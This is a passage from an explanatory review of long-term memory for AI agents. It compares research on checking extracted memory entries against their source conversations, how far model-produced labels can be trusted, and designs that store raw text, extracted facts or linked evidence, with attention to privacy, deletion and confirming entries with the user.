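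Better prompts narrowed these differences. The researchers tried nine versions of the prompt for each method, which raised Qwen's score for whole entries from 12.8 to 46.2 on their measure and left the three leading methods within two points of each other. The methods ranked differently with Llama. The wording of the instruction can evidently matter as much as the method, so the admission rates above are not the best these models could achieve. But even when a separate test supplied the correct evidence and a correct list of parts, Qwen's best method detected only 55.5% of the unsupported entries.

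In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts, and human annotators marked the sentences relevant to each part. A Qwen model judged the claims better when each part came with its own sentences. Repeating all the evidence after every part didn't help and often made the results worse. Liu and Zhao gave their checkers the same passages for every part, so matched evidence might have improved their results. Matching evidence to a composition error would be harder, however, because no sentence corresponds to a reason that nobody gave.

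### The cost of rejecting valid entries

More detailed checking can also remove good memories. Liu and Zhao took entries already known to be supported and, without changing them, added two or four true details to the list that the model had to check. With four extra details, Qwen's acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. Liu and Zhao call this "accumulated verification noise".

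The size of that drop should be treated with some caution. The added details came from other supported entries about the same conversation, but according to the paper, the evidence stayed the same. If the passages in the prompt didn't cover the new details, a careful checker would have been right to reject the entries. In the admission test, listing only an entry's own obligations lowered retention of valid entries much less, from 97.1% to 93.9% for Gemma and not at all for Llama.

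To measure the downstream effect of each kind of mistake, the researchers gave a model the correct memory, a distorted version or no memory, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. A missing one raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the information. The effects are so large partly because each question depended on a single entry. Entries in a real store often repeat a fact, and the planted errors in *MemDoctor* did much less damage when other entries contained the same fact.

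A missing memory can still be the safer failure, as it was in Kwon's tests. An agent that recognises a memory is missing can ask the user, and the downstream tests included only models that usually recognised this. But an agent that has lost the memory of a user's shellfish allergy may not realise it needs to ask before it plans dinner.

Whether a check is worth using depends on how much worse a false entry is than a missing one. Qwen's citation-only check blocked 12 unsupported entries but lost 30 valid ones, so it is worthwhile only if storing a false entry does more than 2.5 times as much harm as losing a true one. Gemma's most detailed check blocked 32 and lost 19, which would be worthwhile even if both mistakes were equally harmful, leaving aside the resources needed to run it.

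Applying one standard to every kind of fact can make the losses worse. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested a system at Meta that builds a memory from a user's existing content before any conversation. The system extracted 4,715 candidate entries from 100 synthetic users. The users' content supported 77.9% of the entries about values and beliefs and 96.2% of the rest. The difference makes sense, because photographs of hikes may show that someone likes hiking but don't show that they believe in conservation.

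The table compares saving everything against filtering by the extractor's own confidence score at two thresholds. The last column is an estimate of how many of the source's important facts the memory still covers.

| Policy | Unsupported share of saved entries | Source facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 7.8% | 85.3% |
| One threshold for all entries | 6.2% | 70.3% |
| A threshold for values and beliefs only | 4.0% | 83.3% |

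Both thresholds kept about four-fifths of the entries, but the targeted one removed more unsupported entries and lost far fewer useful facts. It worked because the errors were concentrated in entries about values, where the confidence score was informative. About 59% of the least confident entries in that category were supported, compared with 90% of the most confident. The researchers chose the category in advance and haven't tested the policy on real users. An entry's category also doesn't help identify composition errors, which can join facts of any type.

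A system that checks an entry only when admitting it to memory will miss any error that a later rewrite adds. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rewriting and recorded how often an event's time had changed, or its status as planned, uncertain or completed. Changes of status rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round for Gemma, and from 12.0% to 92.6% for Qwen. The sets of entries and some settings also changed between rounds, so the rewriting may not explain all of the increase.

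### How reliable the labels are

Language models also produced the labels for the audit. For each obligation, two separate model instances answered three questions: whether the obligation was definite enough to be true or false, whether any of the passages established it, and whether any established the opposite. A fixed rule turned the answers into a label, and another model settled disagreements without being shown which instance had given which answer. This gave more stable results than asking for a label directly. When Liu and Zhao reworded the instructions, agreement was 0.81–0.91 for the three questions and 0.69–0.78 for direct labels.

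Human reviewers agreed with 96.0% of the labels in a sample. If 4% of all 391 labels were wrong, about 16 entries would be mislabelled. Even if all 16 were valid entries labelled unsupported, and Qwen had admitted every one, it would still have admitted 50 of the 62 entries that really were unsupported, or 81%. Errors on that scale wouldn't change the main result.

The labels could be less reliable for the fine distinctions that composition errors often depend on. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a model judge disagreed with a person's hand labels on seven of 50 stored memories. In six of the seven, the memory contained the relevant claim, and the two differed on how certain the memory made it sound. Owolabi and colleagues had two models judge the same 194 entries about values. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 84.0% of them supported and GPT-5 only 62.4%, although the two nearly agreed about other kinds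 of entry. An estimate of how many entries are unsupported can therefore depend heavily on the judge when the entries involve interpretation.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had automated judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, decide whether answers to general questions were factually correct. The judges agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. One common error was to count a true detail as a hallucination because the short reference answer didn't mention it. That error matters less in a memory audit, where the judge should flag any detail the conversation doesn't support.

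BM25, the method used to search for evidence, can also miss a passage that expresses the same fact in different words, so some entries labelled unsupported may have had support elsewhere in the history. Liu and Zhao treated an entry as unresolved rather than unsupported when the search reached its limit. When the checkers were given the wider history, they received the same passages as the labelling models, so missing evidence doesn't explain why they accepted entries that those passages didn't support.

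### Would stronger checkers do better?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the September 2026 audit or repeated it with leading commercial models. The closest test of stronger checkers concerns scientific claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote claims in which the evidence supported the most prominent part but contradicted another part. Finding the contradiction often required combining several passages. They compared these claims with ordinary false claims that had one obvious detail wrong. The results below are for reports of clinical trials.

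| Checker | Ordinary false claims rejected | Composed false claims rejected | Valid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 86.1% |

These detection rates are much better than those in the memory audit. If GPT-5.4 did equally well on the 391 memory entries, it would accept about 9 of the 78 unsupported ones, and only about 3% of the stored entries would be unsupported. It would also discard 62 of the 313 valid entries. Memory entries could be harder to check, because the false scientific claims conflicted with the evidence, whereas most unsupported memories only lack evidence. On charts, GPT-5.4 accepted only 55.9% of the valid claims and Claude only 52.6%.

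Part of the difference between these models comes from how strict they are. When the researchers told Gemini to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, it rejected more false claims but also more valid ones, and its results moved towards Claude's. Listing the relevant facts separately didn't consistently improve results, but explaining how they fitted together did. Like the memory checkers, the models could find the facts but had trouble working out what followed from them.

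Even a perfect check against the source can't catch a false statement that the source supports. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 decided which claims a team of agents should add to a shared store. It admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones. Many of the false claims accurately repeated a false source or another agent's copy of it, so comparing them with the text they cited could not reveal the error.

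## Does it help to keep the original words or ask the user?

Write-time checks miss many unsupported entries, so a memory system also needs a way to deal with those it has already saved. Keeping the original messages helps because an agent or a user can check entries against them. Keeping them rules out extraction hallucination only if the system saves no extracted entries, and then the answering model has to interpret the messages for every answer.

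### What each design prevents

Suppose Nadia asks where to have dinner in Leeds. A system that stores only extracted entries retrieves "Nadia follows a gluten-free diet", and nothing in the store shows that the entry came from one soup recipe.

A system that stores only the conversation retrieves her request for a gluten-free soup for six people. The answering model could still conclude that she avoids gluten, but the mistake would affect only one answer. The next search might also find her message about a dinner guest with coeliac disease, which would suggest that she made the request for the guest.

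A system that links entries to messages retrieves the same false entry as the first system. The link lets the agent open the soup request, but the link helps only if a model or a person reads the request.

| Design | Errors it prevents | Errors it makes correctable | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted entries only | None of the extractor's errors | Those that the user or a later message contradicts | Invented, altered and missing facts, failed searches, misreading |
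| Conversation only | The extractor's inventions and omissions | Misreadings, because the next answer starts from the same words | Failed searches, outdated statements, false statements in the conversation, misreading |
| Entries linked to messages | None through the link alone | Invented, altered and some missing facts | Errors that nobody checks, incomplete links, failed searches, misreading |

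Failed searches are the main weakness of storing only the conversation. Adler and Zehavi's (2026) system, True Memory, stores messages word for word. In *Storage Is Not Memory*, they examined 357 questions that an early version of the system had answered wrongly. When they gave the same model the full conversation instead of the search results, it answered 330 correctly, so the system had usually stored the necessary message but not found it. They attribute about 20 of the 27 remaining errors to faulty reasoning.

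Keeping the original wording doesn't seem to help a model use the memories it retrieves, either. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, the model had a relevant memory but still answered wrongly on 5.1–6.2% of questions when it read raw passages, and on 3.9–6.9% when it read extracted facts. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) identifies another source of error, the step between search and answer in which the system assembles the evidence it has found.

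### Raw text compared with extracted facts

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* offers the most controlled comparison. The researchers stored the LOCOMO conversations as raw three-turn passages, as facts extracted in the style of Mem0, or as one summary per session. They searched each store by meaning, by keyword, and by both, with GPT-5.2 picking the best results from the two searches. GPT-5-mini answered all the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

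| Stored text | Search by meaning | Search by keyword | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Raw passages beat extracted facts by 4 to 10 percentage points with every search method, and storing them required no model calls. But the answering model always received five items, regardless of length. Five raw passages cover 15 turns of conversation, while five facts may be only five sentences, so part of the advantage probably comes from giving the model more text. The search method also mattered more than what was stored.

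Adler and Zehavi report a much larger gap on the same 1,540 questions. Keyword search over the original messages scored 80.5% and search by meaning scored 86.2%, compared with 61.4% for Mem0 and 65.4% for Supermemory. True Memory, which combines both kinds of search and reranks the results, scored 93.0%. They conclude that extraction is the wrong basis for agent memory because it discards details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

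Their own results don't fully support that conclusion. EverMemOS scored highest, at 94.5%, and their introduction lists it among the systems that extract structured records as messages arrive. They later call it "retrieval-based" and leave it out when they claim a gap of about 30 points over every extraction-based competitor. Its score suggests that a system can extract facts and still answer well, although the EverMemOS developers supplied the search results used in the test.

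The gap may also be overstated because Adler and Zehavi were testing their own product, and they acknowledge that their judge is more lenient than those behind many published scores. On another benchmark, LongMemEval, True Memory scored 87.8% and plain search by meaning scored 87.0%, so most of True Memory's architecture added little there. The tests also ran without a filter that True Memory uses in production to decide which messages to store. A deployed version could therefore lose details the way an extractor does, by discarding them before their importance is clear.

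*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured lost detail more directly by checking how many words of the reference answers remained in each kind of memory. By this measure, extracted facts lost 14.5% more of the information than the original dialogue. In one example, the extractor dropped the word "trans" from a description, so the system could find the right entry and still give an incomplete answer. The figure measures omission, so it would not reveal an invented detail in an entry that also contained every word of the answer.

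### The case for extraction

Sun and colleagues also found that extracted facts were easier to search. A query containing "career" returned many irrelevant passages of raw dialogue that merely mentioned a job or a career. An extracted fact can combine what a user said over several turns into one sentence, which gives the search a clearer match. Session summaries also did better than raw passages in the keyword searches above.

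Their system, TriMem, is designed to provide both benefits. It searches the extracted facts, follows their links to the original messages, and gives the answering model both the facts and the messages. It also supplies a profile of each person, built from the extracted facts. The profile could reintroduce the problem, because it includes inferred personality traits and behavioural tendencies.

Extraction also leaves the model less text to read. Adler and Zehavi spent \$0.0129 per correct answer when GPT-4.1-mini read the full conversation each time. Their search system cost about a tenth as much, with nearly identical accuracy. Searching raw text avoids most of the cost of reading the full conversation, but the passages it returns are still longer than a set of short facts.

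### How TierMem decides when to open the source

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, describe TierMem, a system from February 2026 that answers from short summaries when it can and opens the original conversation when it can't. It works as follows:

1. TierMem saves the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens and never changes them. When a page is full, a model summarises it, and ordinary code attaches the page's identifier to the summary.
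2. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the summaries closest to it in meaning. A small model, the router, reads them and decides whether they contain the answer.
3. If the router accepts the summaries, the answering model receives only those.
4. If it doesn't, a model reads the linked pages and extracts relevant facts, each with a supporting quotation. It can then search the summaries and the other pages for up to three rounds before answering.
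5. The system can save the facts it found as new summaries, so that it needn't open the same pages again.

To train the router, Zhu and colleagues ran each training question with and without opening the source. They counted opening the source as the right decision when the summaries lacked the answer and the original pages led to a correct one. The router first learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions. In a second stage, it lost more points for a wrong decision than it gained for a right one, and also lost points for opening the source unnecessarily.

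The table compares the full system with versions that always use summaries or always use the original pages. The token counts include what the router reads.

| Version | Accuracy on LOCOMO | Accuracy on LongMemEval | Input tokens per LOCOMO question | Seconds per LOCOMO question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 67.8% | 260 | 1.24 |
| Router chooses | 85.1% | 75.2% | 3,980 | 6.76 |
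| Original pages always | 87.3% | 80.8% | 7,398 | 17.18 |

On LOCOMO, the router opened the source for 39% of questions and recovered most of the accuracy that the summaries had lost. Zhu and colleagues report that it saved 54.1% of input tokens, but the saving falls to about 46% when the router's own reading is included. Neither figure counts the tokens used to write the summaries. On LongMemEval, the router recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy and saved about a third of the tokens.

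The links themselves may matter less than the original pages. When Zhu and colleagues removed the links and had the system search all the pages instead, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. Among questions for which both versions opened the source, only the linked version was right on 31 and only the unlinked version was right on 25, a net gain of six for the linked version. But it also had a net gain of six on questions that both versions answered from summaries, where the links played no part, so the gain on questions where both opened the source is hard to distinguish from chance.

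### Why a false summary may go unchecked

TierMem's router checks whether the summaries answer the question, not whether they are true. Suppose a summary says that Nadia follows a gluten-free diet, and she asks the agent to choose between two bakeries. The summary seems sufficient, so nothing prompts the router to open the page with the soup request. Its instructions are to rely on the summaries if it can point to a snippet that it could copy into the answer, and an invented fact can be such a snippet.

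The design is much better suited to missing details. If a summary records that a friend recommended a book series but omits the title, a question about the title exposes the gap. Zhu and colleagues classified 378 errors that the summary-only version made on LOCOMO. The needed information was missing in 41.3% of cases, and the summary was too general in another 28.8%. Their list of causes has no separate category for invented facts, so it can't be used to count how often the router relied on one.

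The router also misses some gaps. In one analysis, it relied on summaries that lacked the answer in 96 of those 378 cases. In a second analysis, which counted 431 errors by the summary-only version, it did so in 148 cases. Zhu and colleagues say that the router often reacts to matching keywords without checking whether the summary contains the exact detail.

### What "verified" means when TierMem saves a fact

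After TierMem opens the source, it checks each new fact by searching the pages for its supporting quotation. Ordinary code does the matching, so a model can't invent a page identifier. If the quotation doesn't match a page's original text, the code can search the page's summaries. If that fails too, it looks for keywords that the fact shares with the page.

This test is weaker than the entailment checks in ProMem, though stricter than the keyword test. It confirms that a quotation exists but doesn't test whether the fact follows from it. Nadia's conversation contains the sentence "I might take a cookery course", which could serve as the quotation for "Nadia is taking a cookery course". If the test also matches against summaries, a new fact could pass because its quotation comes from an old false summary.

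The system then retrieves up to three similar summaries and has a model decide whether to add the fact, merge it into an existing summary or skip it. A merged summary keeps the links from both versions. The paper describes no further check of the merged wording, although rewriting is a common source of memory errors.

Zhu and colleagues switched off this saving step in their main tests. In a separate experiment, they asked the same 1,540 questions three times and saved the new facts between rounds. The number of questions answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, average token use fell from 3,958 to 2,419, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.5%. The token savings are probably larger than a real user would see, because the system was answering questions for which it had just saved the relevant facts. Zhu and colleagues also didn't count how many of the saved facts the conversation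 supported.

### Separating evidence from claims

Two systems from May 2026 store the original words and the extracted claims as different kinds of record. In the first, Eywa, the evidence is the authoritative record, and the extracted facts are an index that helps the system find it. Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a process that first saves the user's message and uses fixed rules to mark details such as dates, names, amounts and web addresses. A language model then proposes facts, and the system accepts a fact only if it passes four checks:

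$$V = V_{\text{support}} \wedge V_{\text{hard}} \wedge V_{\text{subject}} \wedge V_{\text{act}}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". $V_{\text{support}}$ requires the fact's wording to overlap with the source, and $V_{\text{hard}}$ requires details such as dates and amounts to match it. $V_{\text{subject}}$ checks that the person or thing the fact is about appears in the source or in a list of known entities. $V_{\text{act}}$ preserves negation and uncertainty, so it should stop "might take a course" from becoming "is taking a course".

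The checks would probably miss some of the errors in the earlier examples. If a user writes that her father is allergic to penicillin, the false entry "The user is allergic to penicillin" could pass because it shares most of its words with the message and the user is presumably a known entity. A composition error could also pass, since all its parts may appear in the source.

Joshi tested the process on 143 samples, and it rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, most often for too little overlap or an invented detail such as a date. About two-thirds of the proposed facts contained no detail that $V_{\text{hard}}$ could compare. We can't tell from the rejection count how many of the 121 accepted facts were unsupported.

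Eywa normally retrieves only the compact facts, not the messages they came from. For some questions, such as those asking for a list, a count or an exact detail, it also searches the original conversation and can return up to six short excerpts. It answered 90.19% of the LOCOMO questions correctly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the memories and answered the questions. This is the developer's own result and, like the other LOCOMO scores in this section, it leaves out the 446 adversarial questions. False entries could be especially damaging on questions like these, where the correct answer is that the conversation doesn't say, so the scores may miss part of the problem.

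The second system, MemIR, places stricter limits on what can count as a fact. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, draw on the psychological work on source monitoring. They store verbatim passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims, and only claims may serve as facts. Each claim $x$ must have at least one supporting passage from the set of stored passages $S$:

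$$\emptyset \neq \operatorname{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

The rule guarantees that each claim has a link, but not that the linked passage proves it. A language model writes the claims, so it could link "Nadia follows a gluten-free diet" to the soup request and still satisfy the rule. MemIR has an advantage over TierMem here because it gives the answering model each claim together with its linked passages. The model sees the evidence whether or not it has detected a possible error, and the prompts for a true entry and a false one now differ.

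MemIR's strictness is a drawback when the extractor misses something. If a search finds a relevant passage that no claim refers to, the system discards the result. The user's original words are still in the store, but the answering model can't use them.

Jin and colleagues report that MemIR scored an average of 48.3 out of 100 on BEAM-100K, a benchmark of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next best system and 37.1 for Mem0. On questions that the conversation couldn't answer, MemIR scored 37.5 and Mem0 scored 20. The improvement is encouraging, but MemIR still often failed to say that it lacked an answer, even though it was instructed to. The benchmark scores answers, so it doesn't measure how many of the stored claims are false.

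### Privacy and deletion

Keeping the full conversation preserves private details that an extractor might have left out. A system that stores only short facts exposes less if someone tricks the agent into disclosing its memory, although those facts may be private too.

However, deleting the raw text doesn't necessarily remove a secret. A user who deletes a conversation may reasonably expect the agent to forget what it learned there, but an extracted entry or summary can still contain the secret.

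Links could make deletion more thorough, because a system could follow them from a message to every entry based on it. This would work less well if links were incomplete or if a merged entry also contained facts from other messages. Deletion also conflicts with keeping a permanent record. TierMem describes its page store as immutable, while Joshi requires that users be able to erase their evidence from Eywa.

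If Nadia deletes the entry about her diet but the system keeps the soup request, a later extraction from the same conversation could write the entry again. To prevent this, the system would need to record her correction as well as delete the entry. If the system deletes the conversation and keeps the entry, nobody can check the entry against the original words.

### Asking the user

Nadia knows whether she eats bread, even if the conversation never mentions it. Asking her can therefore settle some questions that checking the messages can't. If the agent guessed correctly, her confirmation also gives the entry the support it lacked.

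The main chatbots mostly let users correct memories afterwards instead of asking them to approve each one first. ChatGPT has controls for saved memories and for the use of past chats, according to Joshi, who notes that OpenAI has not published the internal design. When Anthropic introduced memory in Claude in 2025, it gave users a summary they could read and edit. Copilot and Gemini also have controls for correcting or blocking memories, according to their developers.

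These controls are less useful if users can't see where an entry came from. Nadia might take "Prefers gluten-free restaurants" for a harmless guess, or for something she once said and forgot. A link to the soup request would show her the mistake. Google has said that Gemini will try to explain which connected information it used in an answer. That helps a user who already suspects an error, but it doesn't provide a source for every stored entry.

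There is little evidence that people regularly review the memories their assistants store. Most respondents to the Android Authority poll saw no need to clean up their assistant's memory, and the poll doesn't measure how many false entries people notice when they do look.

An agent like the one in the 32-day audit, which saved more than 300 entries a day, couldn't practically ask the user to approve each one. It could instead ask only about entries that fail an automatic check. In Liu and Zhao's test, Gemma's most detailed check rejected 51 of 391 entries, and 19 of those 51 were valid. If the agent had asked the user about the 51 and the user had always answered correctly, it would have removed the 32 unsupported entries and kept the 19 valid ones. Another 46 unsupported entries would have stayed in the store because the check had accepted them.

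The wording of the question matters too. Nadia replied "Sounds nice" to a suggestion she may not have meant to follow, and she might agree just as casually if the agent asked, "Your sister has coeliac disease, right?" The agent would learn more by asking, "Did you mean Leila or Rosa?"
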